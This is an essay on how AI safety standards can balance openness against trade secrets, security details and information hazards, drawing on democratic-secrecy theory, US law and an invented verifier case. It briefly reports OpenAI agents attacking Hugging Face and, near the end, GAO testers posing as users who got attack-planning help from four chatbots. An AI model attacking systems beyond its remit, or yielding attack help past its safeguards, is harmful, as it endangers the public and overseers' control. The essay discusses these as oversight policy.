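# Secrecy and openness in setting AI safety standards

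## Who writes AI safety standards and what they want to keep secret

A safety standard for advanced AI is a written rule or criterion for judging an AI system or a developer's safety practices. To write a good one, people have to discuss information that developers normally guard, such as how a model works, where its safeguards fail, and what it can reveal about weapons. Everyone else has a claim to see how the writers arrived at the standard, because they bear the harm if it is too weak and some of the burden if it is needlessly strict. The problem is how to meet that claim without publishing material that would do damage.

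### The standard, the deliberation and the application

A complete AI safety standard has four parts. The threshold is the level of ability or risk at which the rule starts to apply. The test is the procedure for finding out whether a model has reached that level, and the pass mark is the score that decides whether it has. The required safeguards are what the developer must then do, such as filtering the model's answers or securing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). In a standard on hacking, the threshold might be the ability to break into a defended company network without human help. The test might use a set of simulated networks, and the pass mark might be the number of networks breached. The safeguard might be a limit on who gets access to the model.

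The US government's working definition of a standard is in Circular A-119, which the White House budget office (OMB, 2016) issued to federal agencies. The definition includes rules and guidelines for common and repeated use, definitions of terms, sampling procedures, management practices and test methods, so a test for dangerous capabilities counts. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, and therefore a developer's statement of its values.

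OMB also tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which state the required result, over prescriptive ones, which specify the design. Performance standards can help keep safeguards secret, because a rule that a safeguard must stop a given share of attacks doesn't reveal how any company's safeguard works. If a rule instead requires a particular filter, anyone who reads it learns what they will have to get past.

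OMB also says agencies can ordinarily give less scrutiny to standards that are mainly empirical, such as methods of measurement, than to standards that rest on less objective factors. This distinction applies well to AI safety standards, which mix the two. Counting how many test questions a model answers correctly is measurement, but deciding how much help a model may give a would-be attacker means judging what risk other people should run. Biologists and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement.

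Arguments about secrecy often conflate a standard, the deliberation behind it, and its application. The standard is the text plus whatever a tester needs to apply it. The deliberation is everything that led to the text, including evidence, drafts, meetings, objections and votes. The application is the judgement of one company or model against the text, which OMB calls conformity assessment. A developer may have a sound reason to keep its test results private, but that doesn't justify hiding the pass mark. A standards body can also publish a standard in full without explaining why it set the pass mark at 60 rather than 40.

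### Who writes them

Government agencies write some standards. Under *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), the Information Technology Laboratory of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works by canvass, sending a draft to a list of interested parties and collecting their votes and comments. Formal standards organisations write others. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization, and a legal briefing on Mondaq notes that companies already commission audits against ISO 42001, its standard for how organisations manage their AI. Industry groups also write standards. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of large AI developers, has written a definition of a frontier model based on whether the model outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

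The remaining kind of body is the private verifier, a non-government organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, that assesses AI systems, often by methods it wrote itself. Both are small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, and they guess that the whole field of specialised safety evaluation, including government institutes, employs a few hundred people. In December 2025 METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. A verifier also sets a standard on its own when it chooses which questions to put to a model and which score is alarming, even if it doesn't call the result a standard. California's SB 813, a 2026 law, makes this practice official by having applicants for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) propose their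 own benchmarks and methods (text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

This raises a question of legitimacy, meaning whether people who have to live with the verifier's decisions have good reason to accept them. Voters did not elect the verifier and cannot remove it, and the companies it assesses often pay it. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and they warn of "rubber stamping" where auditors compete for contracts from the firms they audit. A verifier also needs the developer's permission to examine the next model, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Individually negotiated contracts often limit what it may publish.

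In 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI supplied the credits free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press item on the site of SB 813's author. This suggests that a verifier of METR's size would struggle to do such work if the company under examination refused to help, though it is no evidence that METR went easy on OpenAI.

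There is still a decent case for private verifiers. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan made the usual argument in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, that the industry can't be expected to grade its own homework. Brundage and colleagues add that governments may lack the technical expertise and speed to do the job alone. Several of those authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little. Still, developers' own rules are a poor substitute. Brundage and colleagues also find that company safety frameworks often set the bar for unacceptable risk very high and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work.

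### The demand for openness and the usual norms

People who want standards set openly have three main reasons: those affected by a standard can object before it takes effect, outsiders find errors that insiders missed, and the public can see when standard-setters do someone a favour.

Two older cases illustrate the last two reasons, though both concern software rather than a safety standard. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the California bill, describes both. In 2020 Twitter introduced a tool that cropped photographs automatically. Users noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed this. In the 1980s American Airlines extended its booking program to other airlines, and an audit found that the program put American's flights at the top of every search even when they were longer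 or more expensive. The company's president defended this before Congress, saying it was why the company had built the system. The airline case is the closer parallel because a competitor wrote the ranking rule and the travel agents who relied on it could not see it.

Standards bodies have long had norms that answer these concerns. OMB lists five attributes of a voluntary consensus standards body, its name for a private organisation whose standards federal agencies should normally use in preference to writing their own:

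- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts and prepare objections, gives participants access to one another's views and objections, and resolves conflicts fairly.
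- Appeal: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, sets similar rules in its *Essential Requirements*. A developer of American National Standards must have written procedures, announce its projects, consider and answer objections, and offer an appeal. For safety standards, ANSI's traditional criterion for balance is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on the voting body, which is stricter than its criterion for other standards. NIST treats the *Essential Requirements* as the final authority over its own laboratory's procedures.

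OMB's revision of the circular is a fair example of open rule-making. In 2012 OMB asked for views, held a public workshop and received about 70 comments. It published a draft in 2014 and received over 80 more. It then changed the text, for example by asking agencies to consider how easily people can register for and navigate the websites where standards bodies let them read standards. The revision took effect in January 2016, almost four years after the first request. If a standard for AI models took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the systems it described by the time it was finished.

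These norms have less force over a private verifier than their familiarity suggests. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, trace them to antitrust law, trade law, public procurement rules and institutional habit. Those sources may put little pressure on a verifier that sells assessments to AI companies. OMB's circular governs the conduct of federal agencies, and it lets them use other standards where no suitable consensus standard exists, as is now the case for much of AI safety. The criteria also lack a generally accepted definition and organisations apply them differently (Contreras 2019, *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*), so a verifier can claim to be open and balanced without promising much.

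### Four grounds for secrecy

Developers and verifiers give four reasons for keeping part of the process closed.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In a 2026 proposal quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic gives a model's architecture, cost and size as examples of what an evaluator should not disclose.

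A security-sensitive detail is a fact about a model or its safeguards that would help someone steal the model or defeat the safeguards.

An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A held-out test is one whose questions the tester keeps secret so that developers cannot train models on them. If a model had already seen the answers, its score would not measure its ability.

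All four can be genuine, but they are also convenient for a company that doesn't want to explain a bad result or a verifier that doesn't want to defend a weak test.

Keeping this information secret conflicts with the usual norms of standard-setting. OMB's definition of due process includes access to other participants' objections. Suppose an engineer objects that the draft test misses a known way around her company's filter. Every participant who reads her objection learns the way around the filter. The traditional norms give little help here because they developed around a different kind of information. The intellectual-property policies that OMB expects of a consensus body deal with patents, which are public documents, so the hard question is who may use the invention and at what price. A trade secret or a dangerous fact, however, loses its protection when a participant repeats it outside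 the room.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. The verifier, its draft and all the figures are made up, and the documents appear by type only.

A private verifier with thirty staff is drafting a standard for deciding when an AI model gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Half its income comes from developers whose models it assesses, and the other half from a charitable foundation. A panel of nine will vote on the text: three of the verifier's staff, two biosecurity scientists, two engineers from developers that pay the verifier, one insurer and one public-health official. Several developers have said they will follow the standard, and a government department plans to require it of the models it buys. The panel has twelve working documents.

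| No. | Document | What it records | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition of the threshold | What counts as serious help, and to whom | Standard |
| 2 | Threat description | Which attackers the panel has in mind, and where a model might help them | Deliberation |
| 3 | Test questions | What testers ask the model | Standard |
| 4 | Scoring rule | How graders mark the answers, and the pass mark | Standard |
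| 5 | Required safeguards | What a developer must do once a model crosses the threshold | Standard |
| 6 | Results for named models | Scores from a trial run on five existing models | Application |
| 7 | Safeguard settings | How particular developers have configured their protections | Application |
| 8 | Developers' comments | Written responses to the draft, some marked confidential | Deliberation |
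| 9 | Expert reviews | Outside scientists' opinions of the test | Deliberation |
| 10 | Minutes | What panel members said in meetings | Deliberation |
| 11 | Votes | Who voted for what, with any dissents | Deliberation |
| 12 | Funding and interests | Who pays the verifier, and the panel members' outside ties | Deliberation |

Document 6 does not fit neatly in its row. The scores are judgements on particular models, but they are also part of the reasons for the standard, because the panel looked at them when it chose the pass mark.

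The two developers with engineers on the panel have asked for documents 6, 7 and 8 to be kept secret. The biosecurity scientists want 2 and 3 kept secret, and one of them would add 9. The verifier's director would prefer to keep the minutes and votes private so that members speak freely. A group of public-health charities has asked to see all twelve documents.

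## What must be public whatever else is secret

If the verifier's director grants every request, the public will see four of the twelve documents: the threshold, the scoring rule, the required safeguards and the record of who pays whom. That is better than it sounds, but those four would be public only because nobody has yet asked to withhold them. A developer could still ask to keep the threshold confidential, and taken alone that request would look no worse than the others. Before it hears any request for an exception, a standard-setting body should therefore decide what it will always publish.

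The UK government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings on military action in Iraq, using a veto that the law reserves for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant Cabinet minutes would always count as exceptional, so it was hard to see how any would be released in under thirty years. Discussing the case in the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska says she thinks all arguments from necessity have this weakness, because once people accept that a serious enough threat overrides a principle, each new threat is a reason to lower the threshold.

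### Thompson's dilemma

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the basic problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see, yet some policies that citizens want will fail if they are public. A surprise inspection stops working once the factory knows the date, so the citizens who wanted the inspection may have to go without that information too. Thompson claims that this conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself" (quoted in Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007).

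Thompson offers two ways to soften the conflict. Secrecy can be partial, so that the public knows the policy but not the details, or temporary, so that the details come out later. An inspectorate, for example, can publish its rules beforehand and its findings afterwards, and keep only the inspection date secret. But whoever chooses which details to hide, and for how long, may choose badly or selfishly. Thompson therefore adds second-order publicity, which requires that the decision to keep something secret be open to public debate. With a held-out test, the questions stay secret, but anyone can debate whether they need to be, who should write them and how often a verifier may reuse them.

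The debate has to actually take place. Thompson remarks, in a passage quoted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, that citizens might well consent to secret policies "if they had the opportunity", but almost everyone who keeps a secret believes that reasonable people would agree with them. Kant's publicity test is hypothetical in the same way. The test is whether a principle could survive being made public, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this might leave room for actual secrecy. The same entry quotes the philosopher David Luban's practical answer that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will have to. A verifier does not meet Thompson's requirement merely by assuring people that its process would stand up to scrutiny.

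Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a publicity principle in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which holds that officials should make public the reasons for their decisions and the information people need to assess those reasons. Sagar quotes the conditions under which the principle allows exceptions. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and to review its details after officials have carried it out.

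These arguments leave room for some secrecy. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that a right to government information is too vague to apply until somebody specifies what it covers. In a democracy the legislature does this, and in doing so it also creates a legitimate area of secrecy. That is a good reply to people who object to every state secret, but it does little to justify secrecy by a private verifier, because no electorate gave the verifier power to decide what other people may know. The verifier's secrecy rules need either a basis in law or the open debate that Thompson asks for.

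### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep when they don't know there is anything to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction for private disputes, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) extended it to governments. An employee who knows that her employer held a closed meeting about her performance can ask what happened there or start looking for another job, but if she doesn't know about the meeting, she can't respond to it, however vigilant she is.

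Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. Bodies writing standards are most likely to neglect the second factor. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister and points out that telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because their main job is to enforce the law. Likewise, a secret shared by nine engineers from AI companies may be deeper than one shared by a group of three that includes an insurer and a public-health official. Timing matters because people who hear about a decision after it takes effect cannot influence it.

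A general notice of secrecy may not be enough to make a secret shallow. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was keeping military secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was hiding radiation experiments on human subjects. Pozen takes this case from Gutmann and Thompson to show that people can know the rules for keeping secrets and still have no real warning of what the secrets are. A verifier's statement that it "withholds some sensitive material" has the same defect. If the verifier instead says that it withholds the names of the laboratory steps on which models gave useful advice, readers can judge what is missing and whether to object.

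Pozen's main remedy is to require officials to disclose what types of action they take, why, by what process and under what legal authority, while letting them keep the particulars secret. A more ambitious version follows Sweden, where departments list their documents in an official register, including some they may refuse to release. The table of twelve documents in the invented case is such a register, and the verifier could publish it today.

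Shallow secrecy is a limited safeguard. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. If people know that a verifier is hiding its trial results, they can demand them, but the decision to hide them may still be a bad one.

### Does the case against secret law cover a voluntary standard?

According to an older argument, some things should not be secret even shallowly. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller tells of a king who writes a legal code, judges his subjects by it and keeps its contents a state secret. His subjects object that they cannot know the rules that will decide their cases. In Fuller's view, the king has failed to make law. The blog post *On Secret Law* (2016) quotes the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill, who draws the same conclusion from several theories of law. If law is a set of rules people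 must comply with, somebody has to tell them the rules.

*Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) describes how secret rules and legal interpretations have governed American surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings. Many of these rules direct officials rather than private citizens, so the people who have to follow them arguably do know them. But Christopher Kutz argues in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) that publicity does more than help individuals avoid punishment, because citizens who cannot know the law made in their name do not know where they stand in relation to their own state.

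Unlike the king's code, a voluntary AI safety standard applies only to developers that sign up to it, and they know the text, so the argument from fair warning doesn't apply to them. But Fuller also wanted laws published so that people could criticise them and could tell when officials were ignoring them. Both reasons apply to a standard that only the regulated companies have read. If the verifier passes a model that should have failed, the company has no reason to complain, and nobody else can see the mistake.

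A standard known only to the companies is not a very deep secret in Pozen's sense. Pozen makes a similar point about secret laws, which officials must at least disclose to those who enforce them. But most of the people who know this standard stand to gain if it is lenient, so they are a poor group to be the only ones who know it.

The strength of the case for publication depends on how people use the standard. A developer wrongs no one by keeping a checklist private if it uses the checklist only internally and never cites it. Once a developer tells the public that its model is safe because it meets a standard, people need the criteria to know what the claim means. When a government department makes compliance a condition of purchase, as in the invented case, the state is acting on the standard and Kutz's argument applies too. Starting to negotiate over publication at that point is awkward,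 so a body that hopes for official adoption should write a publishable text from the start.

*The Transparency Tax* (Woods 2018) weighs the drawbacks of openness in law and finds that the obligations themselves can be made fully public without most of those drawbacks. The paper is not about AI, but its finding should also apply to AI safety standards written as performance standards.

### Who checks the people who know?

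A body that publishes its criteria still has other secrets, and the usual proposal is to let a trusted outsider inspect them. Sagar objects that the public then cannot check the outsider. Sagar (2013) says in *Secrets and Leaks* that lawmakers and judges lack both the information and the ability to work out what harm disclosure would do. Sagar's 2007 article gives the argument in more detail.

To decide whether a secret is necessary, someone has to estimate the harm from releasing it, and nobody can do that in public without releasing it. The job therefore falls to the executive, which is the body citizens wanted to check. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Gutmann and Thompson's conditions don't solve the problem, because stating the reasons for a secret can also do damage. The executive judges how much damage, so it will tend to give very general reasons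 or none.

Sagar's example is the American intelligence budget. Officials argued for decades that they could not reveal even the total, since people would then ask why it had risen or fallen. This argument succeeded for a long time, but the example now counts partly against the need for secrecy, because Congress ordered publication of the total for the main intelligence programme in the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007.

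Sagar argues that giving the secrets to a court or committee moves the danger of abuse somewhere else. Members of a secret committee can't warn the public on their own, as one honest member of an open committee could, because that would defeat the purpose of keeping the committee secret. They have to settle disagreements by something like a majority vote, so a majority allied with the executive can protect it. Overseers may also learn very little. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee found out about warrantless wiretapping from the press. Later review may not solve these problems, because officials can destroy records or insist that release is still dangerous. Some overseers may do excellent work, but citizens can't tell which ones.

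Sagar concludes that democracies in practice depend on unauthorised disclosure. According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), Sagar's book finds no better way to control excessive secrecy than whistleblowing. Whistleblowing is less attractive when the secret is how to make a weapon, since nobody can take back a leaked method.

The objection is strong, but it applies to less of AI standard-setting than it first appears to. Sagar's article is explicitly about secrets that protect intelligence, and it sets aside secrecy in domestic policy and staff consultation. Intelligence agencies sometimes can't admit that a secret exists, whereas a verifier can nearly always say that it has 400 hidden test questions without helping anyone cheat. Sagar's worry applies most fully to information hazards and some security-sensitive details, where even describing what has been withheld may help an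 attacker.

There are ways to improve closed oversight of those secrets. Pozen wants a diverse group of insiders, and defends the special court that approves American surveillance requests against the charge that it is a rubber stamp. The court approves almost every request, but it makes officials revise some of them, and agencies have to justify what they do because they must go before it. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) lists what public reasons achieve: better decisions, less abuse and closer adherence to legal standards. Giving reasons to a sceptical insider could plausibly achieve some of this too. Jonathan Bruno's dissertation, *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, proposes adversarial practices for checking unjustified secrecy. A standards panel could adopt a simple one by appointing someone to argue for release whenever a member asks for secrecy.

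These replies show that closed oversight can improve decisions, but they don't give the public grounds to trust any particular overseer. Outsiders can't tell from a near-perfect approval rate whether the court is strict or lazy. The practical response is to leave the overseer as little as possible to decide alone. If the criteria, the funding and the reasons for secrecy are public, outsiders can check those and have to take someone's word only for the rest.

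### The minimum

A standard-setting body should publish the following six things, whatever else it withholds. The four grounds for secrecy (trade secrets, security-sensitive details, information hazards and held-out tests) almost never apply to them.

1. The standard exists. The body should give its title, scope, version and starting date, and name the developers that have agreed to follow it. This reveals nothing about how a model works, and an attacker learns only that somebody tests models. Nor does it give away any test questions.

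2. The authority behind it. People need to know who commissioned the standard, who approved it, what legal or contractual force it has and who can change it. These are facts about the body's power and contain no technical information, so none of the four grounds applies. The likeliest reason to hide them is embarrassment that nobody gave the body any authority.

3. Who took part and who paid them. The body should name the participants, their employers and their outside interests, and say how much of its income comes from each developer. The price of a particular assessment might be a trade secret, but a share of total income is not. A scientist who works with dangerous knowledge might have reason to fear threats or foreign spies. In that case the body can withhold the name and still publish the person's field and financial ties. The director's worry about frank discussion concerns what people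 say in meetings and is no reason to hide who attended.

4. The criteria that bind. These are the threshold, the type of test, the pass mark and the required safeguards. If they are written as performance standards, publishing them gives away no trade secret or security-sensitive detail. One might object that a published pass mark lets developers tune a model to score just on the safe side of it. The developers that follow the standard know the pass mark anyway, so hiding it from everyone else would not stop them. Nor does a threshold normally create an information hazard, because it describes a level of ability and gives no instructions.

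5. The grounds for each secret. For every withheld document, the body should say roughly what it contains, which of the four grounds applies and who made the decision. Saying that a document contains a company's model architecture does not disclose the architecture. This is the item on which Sagar's objection has most force, because an exact reason can sometimes point to the dangerous part. The body can then describe the material more generally, but it still has to name the ground.

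6. A way to challenge it. The body should say who can object, to whom, by when and how it will reply. A complaints procedure contains nothing that a competitor, thief or weapon-maker could use, and publishing it does not expose a test question. It should be open to people outside the industry. They may have to argue without seeing the secret material, but items 4 and 5 give them something to argue about.

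In the invented case, the verifier must publish documents 1, 5 and 12 and most of document 4. It must include the pass mark from document 4, but it can withhold any model answers to dangerous questions in the marking guide. It must also publish the list of documents, with its reason for withholding each one it holds back. This minimum leaves open whether the minutes and votes should be public.

### When the threshold is itself dangerous

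The hard case is a binding criterion that contains an information hazard. Suppose biosecurity scientists believe that most people who try to make a certain biological weapon fail at one laboratory step. They want to count a model as crossing the threshold if it can get a novice past that step. Publishing this threshold would show would-be attackers where the main obstacle is and what to look for in a model with weaker safeguards.

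The panel can usually write the public rule more generally. It could say that a model crosses the threshold if it lets someone with undergraduate training complete any step at which such people normally fail. A secret annex would then list the steps. The annex should only give instances of the public rule and never relax it. Every developer that must follow the standard should receive the annex. The panel should state in the public text that the annex exists, what kind of material it contains and who approved it.

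A drawback of this solution is that outsiders cannot tell whether the panel left a step off the list because a paying developer's model is good at it. Sagar's objection fully applies here. Including a reviewer with no ties to developers makes such a favour less likely, but the public still has to trust the reviewer.

Mokrosinska's 2026 essay suggests how to keep exceptions like this from spreading. It borrows David Owen's distinction between justification, which relies on reasons available before an act, and vindication, which applies when people later have no reason to regret an act that broke a moral principle. Mokrosinska argues that necessity can at most vindicate a state that breaks its basic principles. A standards body can treat each secret annex as a breach of the minimum that it will have to answer for later, and require a separate decision by people who did not ask for the secrecy.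 It shouldn't treat the possibility of vindication as permission to keep something secret and hope to be forgiven later.

Occasionally, even a general version of the threshold would reveal too much. In those cases, a private verifier should not impose the rule on its own authority. Only a legislature, or an agency that answers to one, should be able to bind developers to a criterion the public may not read, because voters can at least remove the people who made that choice.

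## Sorting the material by the reason for secrecy

In the invented case, the minimum determines how to handle documents 1, 5 and 12 and most of document 4. Somebody has asked the verifier to withhold each of the other eight, usually in full, and usually without saying what harm publication would do. The verifier should ask which passages are sensitive, which of the four grounds covers them and who would be hurt by their publication. If only one paragraph of a thirty-page document is dangerous, the verifier can withhold that paragraph and publish the rest.

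The reason for secrecy matters because it determines what the secrecy protects. Trade secrecy protects a company from its competitors, secrecy about safeguards and weapons protects the public from attackers, and keeping a test secret protects the accuracy of its results. Each reason needs fairly narrow criteria, or developers will cite whichever one sounds most serious.

### Trade secrets

California's Civil Code defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that is subject to reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Federal law adds that others must not be able to work the information out easily by proper means. A developer that claims a trade secret should therefore be able to say what the information would let a competitor do that it can't do now, and who has already seen the information and on what terms.

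Developers often have a competitive reason to keep a training method secret, because a rival that learned how they select data or reward a model during training could copy it. They restrict who knows these details. This reason almost never applies to a safety threshold, since the standard-setting body wrote it and every competitor has a copy.

Test results are harder to classify, since they cost money to produce and companies guard them. But a competitor can't build a better model from knowing that a rival's model scored 62 per cent on a biology test. The developer is usually worried about customers, insurers and regulators finding out.

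The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar worry in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this material and use it when judging rivals' applications. Monsanto argued that this was a taking of private property for public use, for which the government owed compensation.

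The Court agreed that trade secrets are property and decided the case largely by when Monsanto had submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee, so disclosing those data would be a taking. It had no claim for data from after the 1978 law took effect, because it knew the terms and submitted the data anyway in exchange for permission to sell. It also had no claim for data from before 1972, when there was no such guarantee.

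A footnote in the judgment is more useful for AI than the main holding. The Court said that if published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss comes from customers thinking less of the product. The company has not lost an advantage over its competitors, so the loss cannot be the taking of a trade secret. Publishing a bad result on an AI safety test seems to me a close parallel.

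Monsanto's safety data could still include trade secrets because a rival could use the studies to get its own pesticide approved without repeating them. One model's score, however, doesn't help a rival's model. Some results are exceptions. For example, the body can delay a result that reveals an unannounced product, and it can print only the final score when a series of scores during training would show which technique worked.

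Companies also ask for protection of "confidential business information", a much broader category. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. For decades, courts had generally let agencies withhold such figures only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Three justices would still have required genuine harm.

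Almost any document in a developer's files could meet the *Argus Leader* test, so it would be a poor rule for a standard-setting body to copy. The test interprets one word in the federal freedom-of-information law, which covers what agencies may refuse to hand over on request, so it doesn't bind a private verifier. But if a US department adopts the verifier's standard and receives its files, the department might be able to withhold all of them from a journalist who asks.

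In both cases a lot depended on what the government had promised. A verifier isn't subject to the constitutional rule on takings, but its contracts can restrict it in much the same way. A blanket confidentiality agreement would make it hard to sort documents later, so the verifier should tell developers what it will publish before they send anything, and promise confidentiality only for passages that meet the trade-secret definition.

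### The xAI suit

Elon Musk's company xAI is testing how far a trade-secret claim can go against a disclosure law. AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers topics including the data's sources, types and intellectual-property status, and whether they include personal information, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the law. xAI sued in December 2025, saying its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its complaint also stresses what it spent on finding good data and how it guards them, according to the National Law Review. These points match the two parts of the legal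 definition of a trade secret.

But the law requires only a summary of the datasets, and xAI had to show that the summary would reveal a trade secret. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that he found the takings claim too abstract. The law doesn't explain how much a "high-level" summary must disclose, which may have made a precise claim difficult. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that xAI acknowledges this gap in its complaint. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, according to Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI. This suggests that a developer can write one without ruining its business, although it could also mean that the summaries reveal little.

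The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so California can still enforce the law against xAI.

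xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court had split on this question in a case about California's climate laws. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report emissions across the supply chain and to assess climate-related financial risk. By a loose analogy, a state that writes an AI standard may be on safer ground if it makes developers publish their own test scores than if it makes them publish forecasts of catastrophe. The court relied partly on the importance of emissions figures to investors, so I wouldn't lean on the analogy too hard.

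The case so far is useful for sorting documents because of its demand for a specific claim. "Our evaluation data are trade secrets" is also too abstract. The developer has to point to the passage and say what a rival would learn from it.

### Security-sensitive details and information hazards

Engineers have long distrusted safeguards that work only if they stay secret. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. By that standard, a filter is weak if its developer can't reveal how it works.

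This is a good objection to hiding a safeguard's general design. It is a weaker objection to hiding the exact settings, because nobody yet knows how to build a language model filter that withstands an attacker who has studied it in detail. A detail should therefore count as security-sensitive if it would help a competent attacker who already knows the public literature. Such an attacker would gain little from learning that a developer screens its model's answers with another model, but a lot from a list of the topics that the screen misses.

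Information hazards are harder to define. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts them partly by how the information gets across. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

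In the invented case, a test question with its model answer may be a data hazard, while the threat description is more likely to be an idea or attention hazard. Redacting details works fairly well for a data hazard but can make an attention hazard worse, because a black bar in a paragraph about one laboratory technique shows the reader where to look. In that case, the verifier should rewrite the passage in more general terms instead of redacting it.

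Bostrom's typology of information hazards is too broad to serve as a list of reasons for secrecy, because it includes the risk that competitors obtain a firm's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment from true facts about oneself. A body allowed to withhold anything in the typology could withhold a bad test result. In standard-setting, information hazard should be a ground for secrecy only when the information could help someone cause mass harm.

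Even then, only added help counts, meaning the help a dangerous reader would get from the document beyond what that reader could find elsewhere. The verifier should choose a specific reader, such as a chemistry graduate with a few months to spare, and ask what that person could already find. Printing a fact that is already in a textbook adds little. Saving time also counts as help, because fifty public facts are more useful to an attacker in the right order on one page than scattered across fifty places.

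*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, offers a practical line between what can and can't be printed. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, and its authors developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It asks developers to report, among other things:

- what ability the test measures and how that ability relates to the threat;
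- how many questions there were, of what type, and how graders marked them;
- which version of the model the testers used and how they tried to get its best performance;
- the scores, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty;
- how well humans did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison;
- what the developer concludes, and what result would have changed its mind.

A reader can judge a good deal about a test from this list without learning anything about weapons. STREAM also calls for an example question, which could be hazardous, but the verifier can choose a harmless one of the same type. The verifier can safely publish a total score but should avoid giving a separate score for every laboratory step, because an attacker could use those to work out what to ask the model about. The main weakness of this approach is that a perfectly reported test can still consist of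 bad questions, and outsiders who see only one of them may not notice.

### A case of graded withholding

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had to draw this kind of line in 2026. That spring, its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots showed some resistance, but in less than 12 hours each had given information that could help an attacker. GAO released the report on November 18.

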